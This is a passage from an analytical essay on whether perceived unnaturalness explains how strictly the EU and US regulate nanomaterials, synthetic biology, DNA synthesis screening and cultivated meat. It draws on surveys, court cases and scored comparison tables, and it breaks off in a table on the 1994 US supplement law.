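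Promoters of nanotechnology, many of whom hoped to avoid a repeat of the GM conflict, also appealed to naturalness. At a debate hosted by EFSA, Frans Kampers of Wageningen University said that most nanoparticles in food are of natural origin. Milk, for instance, contains clusters of protein not much larger than 100 nm. Popular introductions to the field often mention the tiny hairs on geckos' feet and the water-repellent surface of lotus leaves.

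These examples are true, but they are weak evidence of safety. People have drunk milk for thousands of years, and that does not show that carbon nanotubes are safe. Some natural materials are also dangerous, including asbestos. In 2014, IARC's experts judged MWNT-7, a carbon nanotube, "possibly" carcinogenic. At the same meeting, they put fluoro-edenite, a natural fibre from the area around Mount Etna, in the highest category, for proven human carcinogens. It is also unclear whether the framing had much effect, since people viewed nanotechnology favourably and many had hardly heard of it.

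Nanotechnology researchers saw higher risks to health and the environment than the public did, according to a summary from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. The public saw higher risks in many other areas, and the researchers expected more benefits. Any pressure for strict rules on health or environmental grounds was therefore more likely to come from specialists than from voters.

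Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, surveyed three groups of American and Canadian experts in 2010. One group developed nanomaterials, another studied their effects on health and the environment, and the third worked for government agencies. The 404 who replied were 23% of those contacted.

| View of nanotechnology | Developers | Health and environment scientists | Government |
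| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |

The government group also favoured precaution the most and trusted voluntary measures the least. Beaudrie and colleagues' regression explained 39% of the variation in how risky experts thought nanomaterials were. The strongest predictor was how risky an expert considered ten other technologies and products, including GM crops, vaccines and lead paint (standardised coefficient 0.41). Next came seeing the risks of nanomaterials as new and uncertain (0.21), then a preference for precaution (0.19). An expert's group explained only about 4% of the variation on its own.

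The survey showed that novelty mattered to regulators, but it did not measure perceived naturalness, so it cannot show whether that mattered too. Seeing nanomaterials as risky could have led to a preference for precaution, rather than the reverse.

### The rules on nanomaterials

The EU's rules on nanomaterials began with cosmetics. A 2009 regulation requires labels to show the word "nano" in brackets after the name of each nanomaterial ingredient. Companies must notify the Commission six months before most products containing nanomaterials go on sale. Nanoscale colourants, preservatives and ultraviolet filters need approval.

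In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the notification duty for nanomaterials as part of a simplification of chemicals law. Member states restored the duty but removed the six-month wait, and a committee of the European Parliament agreed with them on nanomaterials in April 2026 (National Law Review, *Chemicals Omnibus VI*, 2026). The committees' text requires companies to identify the material and give its particle size and physical and chemical properties (European Parliament, *Simplification of certain requirements and procedures for chemical products (Omnibus VI)*). Ministers gave final approval on 19 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026), so the duty remains in a lighter form.

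Food law has required similar labels since December 2014. Engineered nanomaterials also fall under the EU's rules on novel foods, so a company needs authorisation to use a new one as an ingredient. This puts them on the same step of the stringency scale as GM food.

Most other uses fall under REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. At first, a company could cover the nanoscale form of a substance with data on its ordinary form. Since 1 January 2020, amended annexes have required companies to describe each nanoform by its size, shape and surface, and to supply data relevant to it. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, checks registrations, and its *Decision on a Compliance Check of a Set of Nanoforms* (2023) ordered a company that had registered multi-walled nanotubes to supply missing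 information.

Some governments wanted more disclosure, and since 2013 France has required companies to declare each year any nanomaterial they make, import or distribute in amounts of at least 100 grams. The European Commission decided against an EU-wide register and set up an online observatory instead.

American rules are lighter. The EPA started with a voluntary reporting programme in 2008. Since 2017 it has required companies to report once on the nanoscale chemicals they make or process, including the volume, the uses and any existing safety data, but it does not require new tests. The agency decides whether a chemical is new by its molecular structure, not its particle size. Nanoscale titanium dioxide therefore counts as existing titanium dioxide, but carbon nanotubes, whose structure differs from that of other forms of carbon, count as new and are reviewed before manufacture. The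 FDA issued guidance on nanomaterials in food and cosmetics in 2014 and requires no "nano" label.

### Why most uses need no approval

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, thinks nanotechnology has too many rules. In *Lessons for New Technologies*, he argues that regulators, the media and activists stigmatise new technologies that are at least as safe as existing ones. The opinion surveys show little sign of stigma, and the rat experiments make his claim about safety hard to defend for long nanotubes. That claim may well be true of many other nanomaterials, which face the same labels and paperwork.

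If Siegrist was right, the law could have stayed fairly light because nanotechnology seemed ordinary and voters did not press for stricter rules. Calm opinion can explain why no European government tried to ban the technology as a whole, but not why the EU adopted nano labels for cosmetics in 2009, when much of the public had no view. The concern came from specialists and officials, who had stronger views on the risks.

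A rival explanation is that lawmakers had trouble defining what they were regulating. In 2011 the European Commission recommended that a material count as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nm. If half the particles in a powder are 50 nm across and half are 1,000 nm, the whole powder qualifies, even though the small ones make up only about 0.01% of the mass, since (50/1,000)³ = 1/8,000. To check whether a material qualifies, a laboratory has to count and measure individual particles, often under an electron microscope and often after separating clumps. A revised definition in 2022 kept the threshold of one half but limited the term to solid particles.

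The Commission's general definition of nanomaterials includes natural and accidental particles, while the rules for cosmetics and food cover only intentionally made materials. Food law therefore distinguishes natural nanomaterials from artificial ones, as Siegrist's account of consumers would suggest. There is also a practical reason, since companies would otherwise have to put a "nano" label on many ordinary foods.

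Engineered nanomaterials are hard to define, and exposure to them is hard to measure. Traffic and cooking release particles of the same size, which a simple particle counter cannot distinguish from engineered ones. Knowledge gaps remain even for everyday products. According to Bergeson (2026), in *EUON Study Identifies Knowledge Gaps on Nanomaterials Used in Flame Retardants*, a study the EU observatory published in September 2026 found such gaps for nanomaterials in flame retardants.

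Difficulties in defining and detecting nanomaterials probably delayed the law. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended in 2004 that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, and the REACH annexes on nanomaterials followed 16 years later. But the EU regulated nanomaterials in cosmetics in 2009, two years before it had a general definition. Difficulty of detection does not always lead to light rules either. The EU put gene-edited plants under its strictest plant law, although laboratories cannot always detect the editing.

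Existing statutes explain the difference in how strictly edited plants and nanomaterials are regulated better than perceived naturalness does. Edited plants fell into a legal category that already required approval. Most nanomaterials fell under chemicals law, which requires registration and data for thousands of substances, including some very toxic ones, but seldom requires advance approval. Nanomaterials used in food faced stricter rules because food law is stricter in general.

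### Scores

Perceived unnaturalness is low for nanomaterials as a group, although this rests on Siegrist's prediction and on general surveys, not on direct ratings of naturalness. The other scores vary by use:

| Use | Evidence of hazard | EU stringency | US stringency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, rigid carbon nanotubes | High | 2, or 4 for sale to the public if the draft ban takes effect | 3 |
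| Nanomaterials in cosmetics | Low for most | 2, or 3 for colourants, preservatives and ultraviolet filters | 1 |
| New engineered nanomaterials in food | Low, with few data | 3 | 1 |
| Titanium dioxide as a food colouring | Medium, and disputed | 4 | 3 |

The American scores for cosmetics and food count only measures specific to nanomaterials. The score of 3 for titanium dioxide reflects the approval that every food colouring needs in the United States. Nanotubes get a high hazard score based only on animal evidence.

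Comparing these nanotubes with GM crops supports the hypothesis. GM crops seem unnatural, are no more dangerous to eat than other crops and need approval in the EU. The nanotubes cause little public unease and cause cancer in rats, yet companies can register them without approval. Comparing nanomaterials with each other counts against the hypothesis. Perceived unnaturalness is about equally low in every row of the table, but EU stringency ranges from 2 to 4, so something else must explain the differences. Closeness to the body fits them fairly well, since food has the strictest rules, and evidence of hazard fits the proposed ban on selling nanotubes to the public.

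## Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is a branch of biotechnology whose practitioners try to design and build living things much as engineers design machines. News reports often describe it as the creation of artificial life, and few projects sound more unnatural. Yet neither the EU nor the United States has a general law on synthetic biology, which makes it the hardest case so far for the hypothesis that perceived unnaturalness leads to strict law.

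### From inserting genes to designing organisms

Companies made the first GM crops mostly by inserting one or a few genes into an otherwise unchanged plant. Synthetic biologists often add a whole chain of genes, change how an organism controls its own genes, or design DNA on a computer and have a company make it chemically. Jin, Dawson and colleagues, in *Chinese public perceptions of food applications based on synthetic biology*, describe the field's aim as building new biological parts and using them to "reprogram" organisms.

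A well-known example is the malaria drug artemisinin, which comes from the plant sweet wormwood, so its supply depended on the harvest. Researchers in California gave yeast several of the plant's genes and altered the yeast's metabolism so that it turned sugar into a compound that chemists can convert into the drug. The pharmaceutical company Sanofi began large-scale production in 2013.

In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium's entire genome, about 1.1 million DNA letters, from chemically made pieces and put it into a cell of a related species. The new genome controlled the cell, which multiplied. But the genome was a close copy of a natural one and the cell was natural, so the team had not made life from non-living matter.

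The boundary between genetic modification and synthetic biology is unclear. Governments that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, use a working definition from 2016, which the Convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026) repeats. It describes the field as "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology" and covers modifying genetic material as well as designing it, so ordinary gene editing could count. Jin and colleagues cite 99 market-driven applications in 28 plant species as examples of synthetic biology, but the count comes from a review of gene editing. Lawmakers who wanted a separate law would have had trouble defining the field, as they did with nanomaterials.

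### "Playing God" and the Chinese survey

Few people had heard of synthetic biology when governments first discussed it. In the 2010 Eurobarometer survey, only about one in six Europeans had. After reading an explanation, the largest group, just over a third, approved of it on condition that strict laws applied, and hardly anyone thought it needed no special laws. This support for strict regulation came mostly from people who had just learned what the field was.

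Critics often accuse synthetic biologists of "playing God". In a 2010 poll for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, about a quarter of Americans said their greatest concern was that creating artificial life is morally wrong, and about as many chose biological weapons. In *Playing God or Just Unnatural?* (2013), Nicolas Dragojlovic and Edna Einsiedel found that Europeans who believed in God tended to approve of the field less. But many people without a faith also dislike interference with nature.

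Jin and colleagues asked 1,330 people in China about three uses of synthetic biology in food: a soybean, a yeast and a pig. Participants read about each one, reported the first thought or image that came to mind and rated how positive it was from 1 to 7. They also rated each product's risks, benefits, unnaturalness and acceptability on five-point scales. On the whole they accepted the soybean and the yeast but rejected the pig. Perceived benefit influenced acceptance the most. Perceived unnaturalness strongly predicted perceived risk but did not strongly predict acceptance.

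The researchers used structural equation modelling, which estimates several regressions together, so that one factor can affect another through a third. In their model the effect of unnaturalness on acceptance has three parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on risk × effect of risk on acceptance) + (effect on benefit × effect of benefit on acceptance)

A product that seems unnatural can therefore lose some support because it also seems risky, even if seeming unnatural has almost no direct effect on acceptance. This loss is small if people give risk little weight when deciding what to accept. The survey suggests that people can find a product unnatural and worry about it, yet still accept it if they see enough benefit. Earlier work by Dragojlovic and Einsiedel, however, found that people who saw food from engineered yeast as unnatural also accepted it less.

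Jin and colleagues also assume in their model that a bad feeling about a product makes it seem unnatural. They did so because few Chinese participants in an earlier study had mentioned unnaturalness immediately after reading about GM food. Other researchers assume that seeming unnatural causes the bad feeling. A single survey cannot settle which causes which, but Jin and colleagues' assumption matches the affect explanation described earlier.

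### Engineered organisms in the wild

Many synthetic organisms are kept in closed tanks, but some only work outdoors. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Americans thought it appropriate to engineer mosquitoes so that they could not spread disease. Only 32% said the same of bringing back an extinct species, and 21% of making aquarium fish glow. All three uses involve changing an animal's genes and differ most in their purpose, so the result is consistent with the Chinese finding about benefits.

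People may feel differently about a release when it is near their home. In 2016, voters in the Florida Keys took part in a non-binding referendum on a trial of GM mosquitoes made by the company Oxitec. Most voters across the county supported the trial, but about two-thirds of those in Key Haven, the suburb where Oxitec planned to hold it, opposed it. Local opposition led Oxitec to move the trial elsewhere in the Keys, where it released mosquitoes in 2021 after the EPA issued a permit.

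The most disputed outdoor technology is the gene drive, a genetic element that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner. An ordinary gene that sits on one chromosome of a pair reaches half of the offspring, while a gene drive can reach almost all of them. If a fraction p of the relevant chromosomes carry a perfect drive, the fraction in the next generation is:

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)²

Starting from 1%, the drive passes 99% in nine generations if mating is random and carriers survive and breed as well as other animals. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. This rapid spread is also a reason for caution, unrelated to naturalness, because a mistake could reach a whole population and be very hard to undo.

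### From Asilomar to "prudent vigilance"

The usual model for governing biotechnology is a meeting held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The year before, scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg had asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms. The roughly 140 participants at the meeting, most of them scientists, agreed that most of this work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, they wanted better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

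The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, so the rules that followed dealt mainly with accidents. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines for institutions it funded, and in 2013 it extended them to chemically made DNA. Some of the public did not want to leave these decisions to scientists, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some recombinant DNA research. The city passed its own safety ordinance the next year.

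After the Venter Institute's announcement in 2010, President Obama asked his bioethics commission to report on synthetic biology. The commission noted that the experiment had relied on an existing natural cell, and concluded that it did not amount to creating life. It proposed "prudent vigilance", meaning that the government should keep assessing risks and benefits as the field developed and coordinate existing agencies. It did not recommend a moratorium or a new agency. Campaigners thought this far too weak, and in 2012 more than 100 organisations called for a moratorium on releasing or selling synthetic organisms.

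The commission's advice resembled the White House's 1986 approach to GM products. This time the advice came straight after headlines about artificial life, which suggests that an unnatural image alone does not force a government to act.

### The laws that already applied

The EU hardly needed a new law for synthetic biology, because its legal definition of a GMO covers genetic changes that do not occur naturally. In 2014 three scientific committees that advise the European Commission concluded that the definition already covered synthetic biology and would probably continue to. A company therefore needs the same case-by-case approval to release a synthetic organism as to plant a GM crop.

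Work in a sealed laboratory or factory falls under a separate EU directive on GM microbes. A laboratory must notify the authorities before it first uses its premises, even for the safest category of work, and it needs consent to work with dangerous microbes. EU law on GM food is more uneven. It covers food made *from* a GMO but not food made *with* one, so cheesemakers can use an enzyme from an engineered microbe without putting a GM label on the cheese. This exception fits the hypothesis poorly, although it may exist simply because the finished food contains no GMO.

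American companies generally must notify the EPA before manufacturing a microbe that combines genetic material from different genera (groups of related species), and the agency then reviews it. This criterion resembles the intuition Swiney and colleagues describe, that mixing kinds of organism is wrong.

Engineered plants have sometimes fallen outside USDA's authority. In 2013 thousands of people gave nearly $500,000 to a project that promised them seeds for a glow-in-the-dark plant. USDA said it had no authority over the plant because its makers were not using DNA from a plant pest. The project failed for technical reasons. Another company's glowing petunia, which contains mushroom genes, passed a USDA review in 2023 and went on sale the following year. A European seller would need full GMO authorisation for it. The petunia seems about equally unnatural in both places, so the difference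 comes from how each law defines what it covers.

### Sixteen years of talks under the Convention on Biological Diversity

Campaign groups brought synthetic biology to the Convention on Biological Diversity in about 2010, according to ETC Group's *Four Steps Forward, One Leap Back on Global Governance of Synthetic Biology* (2016). They wanted binding international rules. The member governments have discussed the subject at every full conference since, but they have only urged or invited action, not required it. The United States is not a member.

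The early decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity were about regulation. In 2012 governments urged one another to take a precautionary approach, according to the Convention's next decision on the subject. In 2014 they went further and urged members to regulate environmental releases and to approve field trials only after a risk assessment (Third World Network's *CBD Parties urged to regulate synthetic biology* (2014)). The Convention's *Decision COP XIII/17* (2016) added that the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on GMOs, may also apply to living organisms from synthetic biology.

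In 2018 some campaigners sought a moratorium on the release of gene drives. They did not get one, but they welcomed a decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity that called for precaution, according to IP-Watch's *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees Precautionary Approach Synthetic Biology* (2018). The decision, available on the legal database InforMEA as *Synthetic biology*, also called for regular "horizon scanning", a search for new developments that might need attention.

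The emphasis then moved from regulation to helping poorer countries use the technology. The main result of the 2024 conference was a plan to spread skills and technology (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Synthetic Biology*). Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024), writing for Third World Network, which campaigns for stricter rules, called the decision "disappointingly hollow" in *COP16* because it did not explicitly continue the horizon scanning, although some assessment remained, on a smaller scale.

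In August 2026 negotiators in Nairobi drafted the next decision but could not agree whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to take a precautionary approach, or whether to add that it should be "science-based". The draft included one option to set up a new expert group, with artificial intelligence among its possible subjects, and another to declare such a group unnecessary. The full conference in Yerevan ended on 31 October 2026 with a decision on synthetic biology. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) mentions the decision but does not describe it.

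These talks are weak evidence against the hypothesis. Campaigners spent 16 years presenting synthetic biology as a threat to nature, in a treaty body devoted to protecting nature, and obtained no binding rule. But many members already had GMO laws, so they had less need for a new rule.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The rules described so far apply to organisms. Different rules are needed to stop someone from deliberately using the same tools to make a dangerous virus. The main one under discussion is DNA-order screening, in which companies that sell custom-made DNA check each order against sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it.

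The concern dates from 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps, the first taken by private organisations. DNA companies screened voluntarily, and US government guidance from 2010 was also voluntary. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework.

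The replacement U.S. DNA screening policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers.
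- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the US standards agency NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

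The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Some suppliers may screen everyone anyway. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening and can undercut those that do. A later president could also change the policy.

Only Congress can close this gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require every supplier to American customers to screen orders. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Industries rarely ask for regulation, but firms that already screen would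 gain if their competitors had to.

The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for sellers of synthetic DNA. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the US market.

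Present screening coverage is hard to measure. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) of Sentinel Bio, an organisation that promotes DNA security, set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The industry has probably not met these targets yet, since Sentinel Bio would have little reason to set them for 2030 if it had.

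### Strict about accidents, lenient about misuse

Developing biological weapons is illegal nearly everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans it, and many countries make it a crime. The rules on tools that could be used to make such weapons are weaker. No EU-wide law has required DNA suppliers to check what their European customers order, yet a European university must notify the authorities before its new laboratory puts a harmless jellyfish gene into a harmless bacterium.

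Perceived naturalness offers one explanation. A bacterium with a jellyfish gene seems unnatural, but a copy of a dangerous virus seems less so because the virus exists in nature. A law based on whether a genetic change could happen in nature is poorly suited to controlling the danger of an exact copy.

There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. In the 2010 American poll, as many people worried about weapons as about the morality of artificial life, so the public did not ignore misuse. The Asilomar organisers had also left weapons out, and regulators later adopted their focus on containment. Screening is also difficult to legislate, because a single supplier that does not screen, anywhere in the world, weakens the whole system. Most importantly, there has been no known attack with synthetic DNA to force governments to act. Hopkins attributes the recent American momentum to bipartisan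 agreement on national security, support from industry, and biosecurity incidents.

American policy on dangerous pathogens has also become stricter where officials see a hazard. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a July 2026 White House policy is based partly on the principle that some research is too risky to pursue, including dangerous "gain-of-function" work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

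The campaign group Bigger Conversation argues in *AI is Changing the Pace and Scale of Biotechnology* (2026) that the debate about AI and genetic engineering focuses on deliberate misuse and largely neglects organisms released into the environment, while governments loosen the rules on them. This is a fair description of the debate, and the EU is relaxing its rules for some gene-edited plants. But a company still needs approval to release a synthetic microbe in the EU, so binding law remains stricter on release than on the sale of DNA.

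### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Organisms use almost only right-handed DNA building blocks and left-handed protein building blocks. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and scientists think it is at least a decade away.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so the defences of people, animals and plants might largely fail against mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might largely fail too. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Several of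 the scientists had been working towards creating mirror cells.

The warning led to a series of meetings. Many participants at a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025 supported the recommendation, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester later that year to discuss what limits to set. Smaller mirror molecules may be useful as drugs and do not carry the same danger, because they cannot reproduce.

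Unnaturalness does not seem to have caused this restraint, even though a mirror bacterium is about as unnatural as an organism can be. Most of the public had never heard of the idea, and the scientists gave detailed reasons based on hazard. The restraint came so early that, by the measure of Wiener and colleagues, it is one of the most precautionary responses to any technology. It was voluntary at first, like the postponement Berg's group requested in 1974.

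### Do existing statutes explain the lack of new law?

If existing statutes explain how strictly synthetic biology is regulated, synthetic organisms should face about the same rules as GMOs, and the EU and the United States do each treat them much as they treat GM organisms. Governments should also see little need for a separate law, and the European committees and the American commission both found the existing system broadly usable. Finally, rules should be weakest where GMO law does not reach, and orders for synthetic DNA, which it does not cover, had only voluntary rules for many years.

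This rival explanation fits synthetic biology better than the hypothesis does, but does not entirely replace the hypothesis. Existing statutes explain why Europe needed no new law, but not why its GMO law was already strict and defined GMOs by reference to nature. If a bias towards the natural influenced the people who wrote that definition in 1990, it also indirectly influenced how synthetic biology is regulated.

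### The memory of the GM dispute

The conflict over GM crops also affected how scientists and officials approached synthetic biology. For *Governing Synthetic Biology*, Partridge interviewed 30 people involved in the field in the UK, including researchers, policymakers, company staff, funders and campaigners. She uses the term "GM Trauma" for the way past controversies shaped their views. Participants thought those controversies had produced rules that were "draconian" but "probably strong enough" to manage risks to food and the environment, and they expected the conflict to happen again.

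Partridge found that this expectation made the scientific and policy communities more insular. They relied heavily on scientific expertise and sometimes excluded other people from discussions, even though social scientists had worked alongside synthetic biologists for years. The sociologist Claire Marris had earlier called this attitude "synbiophobia-phobia", a fear of the public's fear of synthetic biology.

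British research councils also tried to avoid a repeat of the GM dispute by consulting the public early. In a 2010 public dialogue, about 160 people discussed synthetic biology over several meetings. Their questions were mostly about motives and uncertainty, such as why the researchers wanted to do the work and how they knew they were right. These questions were closer to the distrust that had damaged GM food in the 1990s than to concerns about naturalness, although participants raised those too.

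Memory of the dispute may help explain why governments did not write a new law. Researchers who expect a hostile public have reason to accept strict rules rather than reopen them, and officials who remember the 1990s have reason to agree. This explanation is only an inference from 30 interviews in one country, and the EU reopened its law for gene-edited plants despite the same history.

### Scores

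| Use | Perceived unnaturalness | Evidence of hazard | EU stringency | US stringency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered microbes in sealed tanks | Medium | Low for most | 2, or 3 for dangerous microbes | 3 for most new commercial microbes |
| Synthetic organisms released outdoors | High | Low so far, with few data; potentially high for gene drives | 3 | 3 for most, 0 for some plants |
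| Orders of synthetic DNA | Not measured, probably low | Medium | 0, with binding rules proposed | 1, or 2 for federally funded buyers from October 2027 |

The UK scores 1 for DNA orders under its 2024 guidance, and the US scores 2 because of the duties to report and keep records. A supplier checks each order, but no official has to approve it. The hazard score for DNA orders is medium because the potential harm is very large but nobody is known to have caused any this way. Mirror bacteria have no score because nobody has made any such bacteria.

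The table fits the hypothesis, since the use that probably seems least unnatural has the weakest rules and may be the most dangerous. But it is also the only one of the three uses that GMO law does not cover, and we cannot tell from these scores whether its rules are weaker for that reason or because it seems less unnatural.

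## Cultivated meat and herbal supplements

Herbal supplements and cultivated meat are at opposite ends of the scale of perceived naturalness. Many people buy supplements because they come from plants. In the survey described earlier, respondents rated cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, the least natural of the six burgers. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the meat will be regulated strictly and the supplements loosely, whatever their safety records.

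American law largely fits this prediction. But industry interests could also explain the pattern, because ranchers stood to lose from cultivated meat and supplement makers would benefit from loose rules.

### Safety reviews in Singapore and the United States

Companies make cultivated meat by growing cells from an animal in a closed tank, with oxygen and nutrients, until they form enough tissue to eat. Possible hazards include microbial contamination, residues of the nutrient mixture, and changes in cells that have divided many times. In 2023 the UN's food and health agencies concluded that many of the hazards are already familiar from conventional food.

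Singapore was the first country to approve cultivated meat, in December 2020. Novel foods need approval before they go on sale there, and each approval covers only the stated production process, food categories and amounts, according to the Singapore Food Agency's *Requirements for the Safety Assessment of Novel Foods and Novel Food Ingredients*. The first applicant was Eat Just, an American company that wanted to put cultured chicken in nuggets. The agency told FoodNavigator-Asia (*‘Apply ASAP’*, 2021) that it and a group of outside experts had reviewed data on the process, manufacturing controls and safety tests, and found the chicken safe at the intended levels of use.

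In November 2022, the US FDA (2022) finished its first review of a cultivated meat, a chicken made by the Californian company Upside Foods. It had no further questions about the company's conclusion that the chicken was safe. Upside also needed approval from the USDA, which regulates poultry, and received it in June 2023. Wildtype, which makes cultivated salmon, completed its FDA review in May 2025 and did not need USDA approval.

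Both companies have since sued Texas over its ban, and their lawyers at the Institute for Justice report no recalls and no health complaints in *Plaintiffs-Appellants’ Opening Brief* (2026). This is weak evidence of safety because so few people have eaten the products. In 2026 only one was on sale in the United States, a salmon served at four restaurants, according to the Aberdeen Insider's *Lab-grown meat could still be a long way from widespread availability*. The regulators' reviews are better evidence, although they depend on data the companies supplied.

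### The bans

Italy banned the production and sale of cultivated meat in December 2023, with fines of €10,000 to €60,000. The agriculture minister, Francesco Lollobrigida, spoke of protecting health, jobs and Italian food culture. Coldiretti, the country's largest farmers' association, had campaigned and collected signatures for the ban.

Even without the ban, no company could have legally sold cultivated meat in Italy, because the product needs authorisation under the EU's novel food rules and none had been granted. The ban may also be unenforceable. EU countries must send draft rules on products to the European Commission and wait before adopting them, and Italy adopted its law without completing that procedure. Under EU case law, national courts can refuse to apply such a law.

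Florida became the first American state to ban cultivated meat when Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law on 1 May 2024. Alabama followed that year, and Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas in 2025. South Dakota became the eighth in 2026. Some of these bans are temporary. The Texas ban lasts two years from September 2025, and South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 124* (2026) prohibits sales from July 2026 to the end of June 2031.

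Legislators and officials gave three main kinds of reason:

- **Protecting farmers.** DeSantis promised that "we will save our beef" (WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026)). In Texas, the bill's lead sponsor in the House said its goal was to protect the state's agriculture industry.
- **Naturalness and tradition.** The Texas agriculture commissioner said that meat had "better come from a pasture, not a lab", according to Quality Assurance Magazine. A South Dakota legislator described the process as "a petri dish that's full of hormones and sludge".
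- **Safety.** The official analysis of the Texas bill mentioned contamination and long-term health effects, as well as disruption to livestock markets (Washington Examiner's *As Texas bans lab-grown meat, Trump’s FDA, USDA advance it*). Opponents in South Dakota alleged that the products contain carcinogens.

The evidence for the safety argument was thin. According to the companies' brief, no Texas legislator or official cited a scientific study, and a witness from the state health department said she had no information about whether cultivated meat was a public health risk. The law bans only the sale of cultivated meat, so Texans may still eat it or give it away, which makes little sense if it is dangerous. Texas requires a warning for raw shellfish, a natural food that does make people ill. The brief is one side's case, but the text of the law supports its point about sales.

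South Dakota's governor, Larry Rhoden, vetoed a permanent ban on cultivated meat before he signed a temporary one. In his veto letter, quoted by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon in *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*, he said legislators "won't catch me eating these products" but objected to banning a lawful, federally regulated food.

### The court challenges

Upside argued that a federal law on poultry inspection overrides Florida's ban. On 23 March 2026 a federal appeals court found this argument unlikely to succeed and refused to suspend the ban. The lawyer Simpson explains in *Lab-Grown Meat Meets the Supremacy Clause* that the court distinguished between rules on how a poultry plant operates, which are reserved to federal law, and a ban on a whole product, which a state may impose.

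The judges compared Florida's law to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat (Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026)). Neither food comes from a laboratory, and states banned them mostly out of concern for the animals. American legislators are therefore willing to ban a food on moral grounds even if nobody considers it artificial.

The companies' remaining argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from favouring local businesses over out-of-state ones. Upside's claim under this doctrine was still before the Florida trial court after the appeal ruling, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida’s Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*. In Texas, a judge let the same claim proceed in January 2026 but refused to suspend the ban, partly because the companies had little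 business in the state. The companies appealed and filed their brief in June.

The doctrine makes legislators' stated reasons more informative than usual. A legislator who says that a ban protects local ranchers gives the companies evidence against it, so legislators had a legal reason to talk about safety or naturalness instead. Even so, Texas has conceded in court that the legislative record contains statements that protecting the state's agricultural industry was part of the law's purpose. These statements do not prove that ranchers asked for the bans, because protecting ranchers is also popular with rural voters.

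### The American supplement law of 1994

In the United States, a company must normally show a "reasonable certainty of no harm" and get the FDA's approval before putting a new additive in food. In the early 1990s the FDA tried to apply this requirement to some supplements. Two federal appeals courts rejected the attempt in 1993, in cases about blackcurrant oil capsules. They reasoned that a capsule's only active ingredient has not been added to a food.

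Congress settled the matter with the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, which took supplement ingredients out of the definition of a food additive. The two sets of rules now differ as follows:

| Question | Food additive | Supplement ingredient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the FDA have to approve it? | Yes | No |
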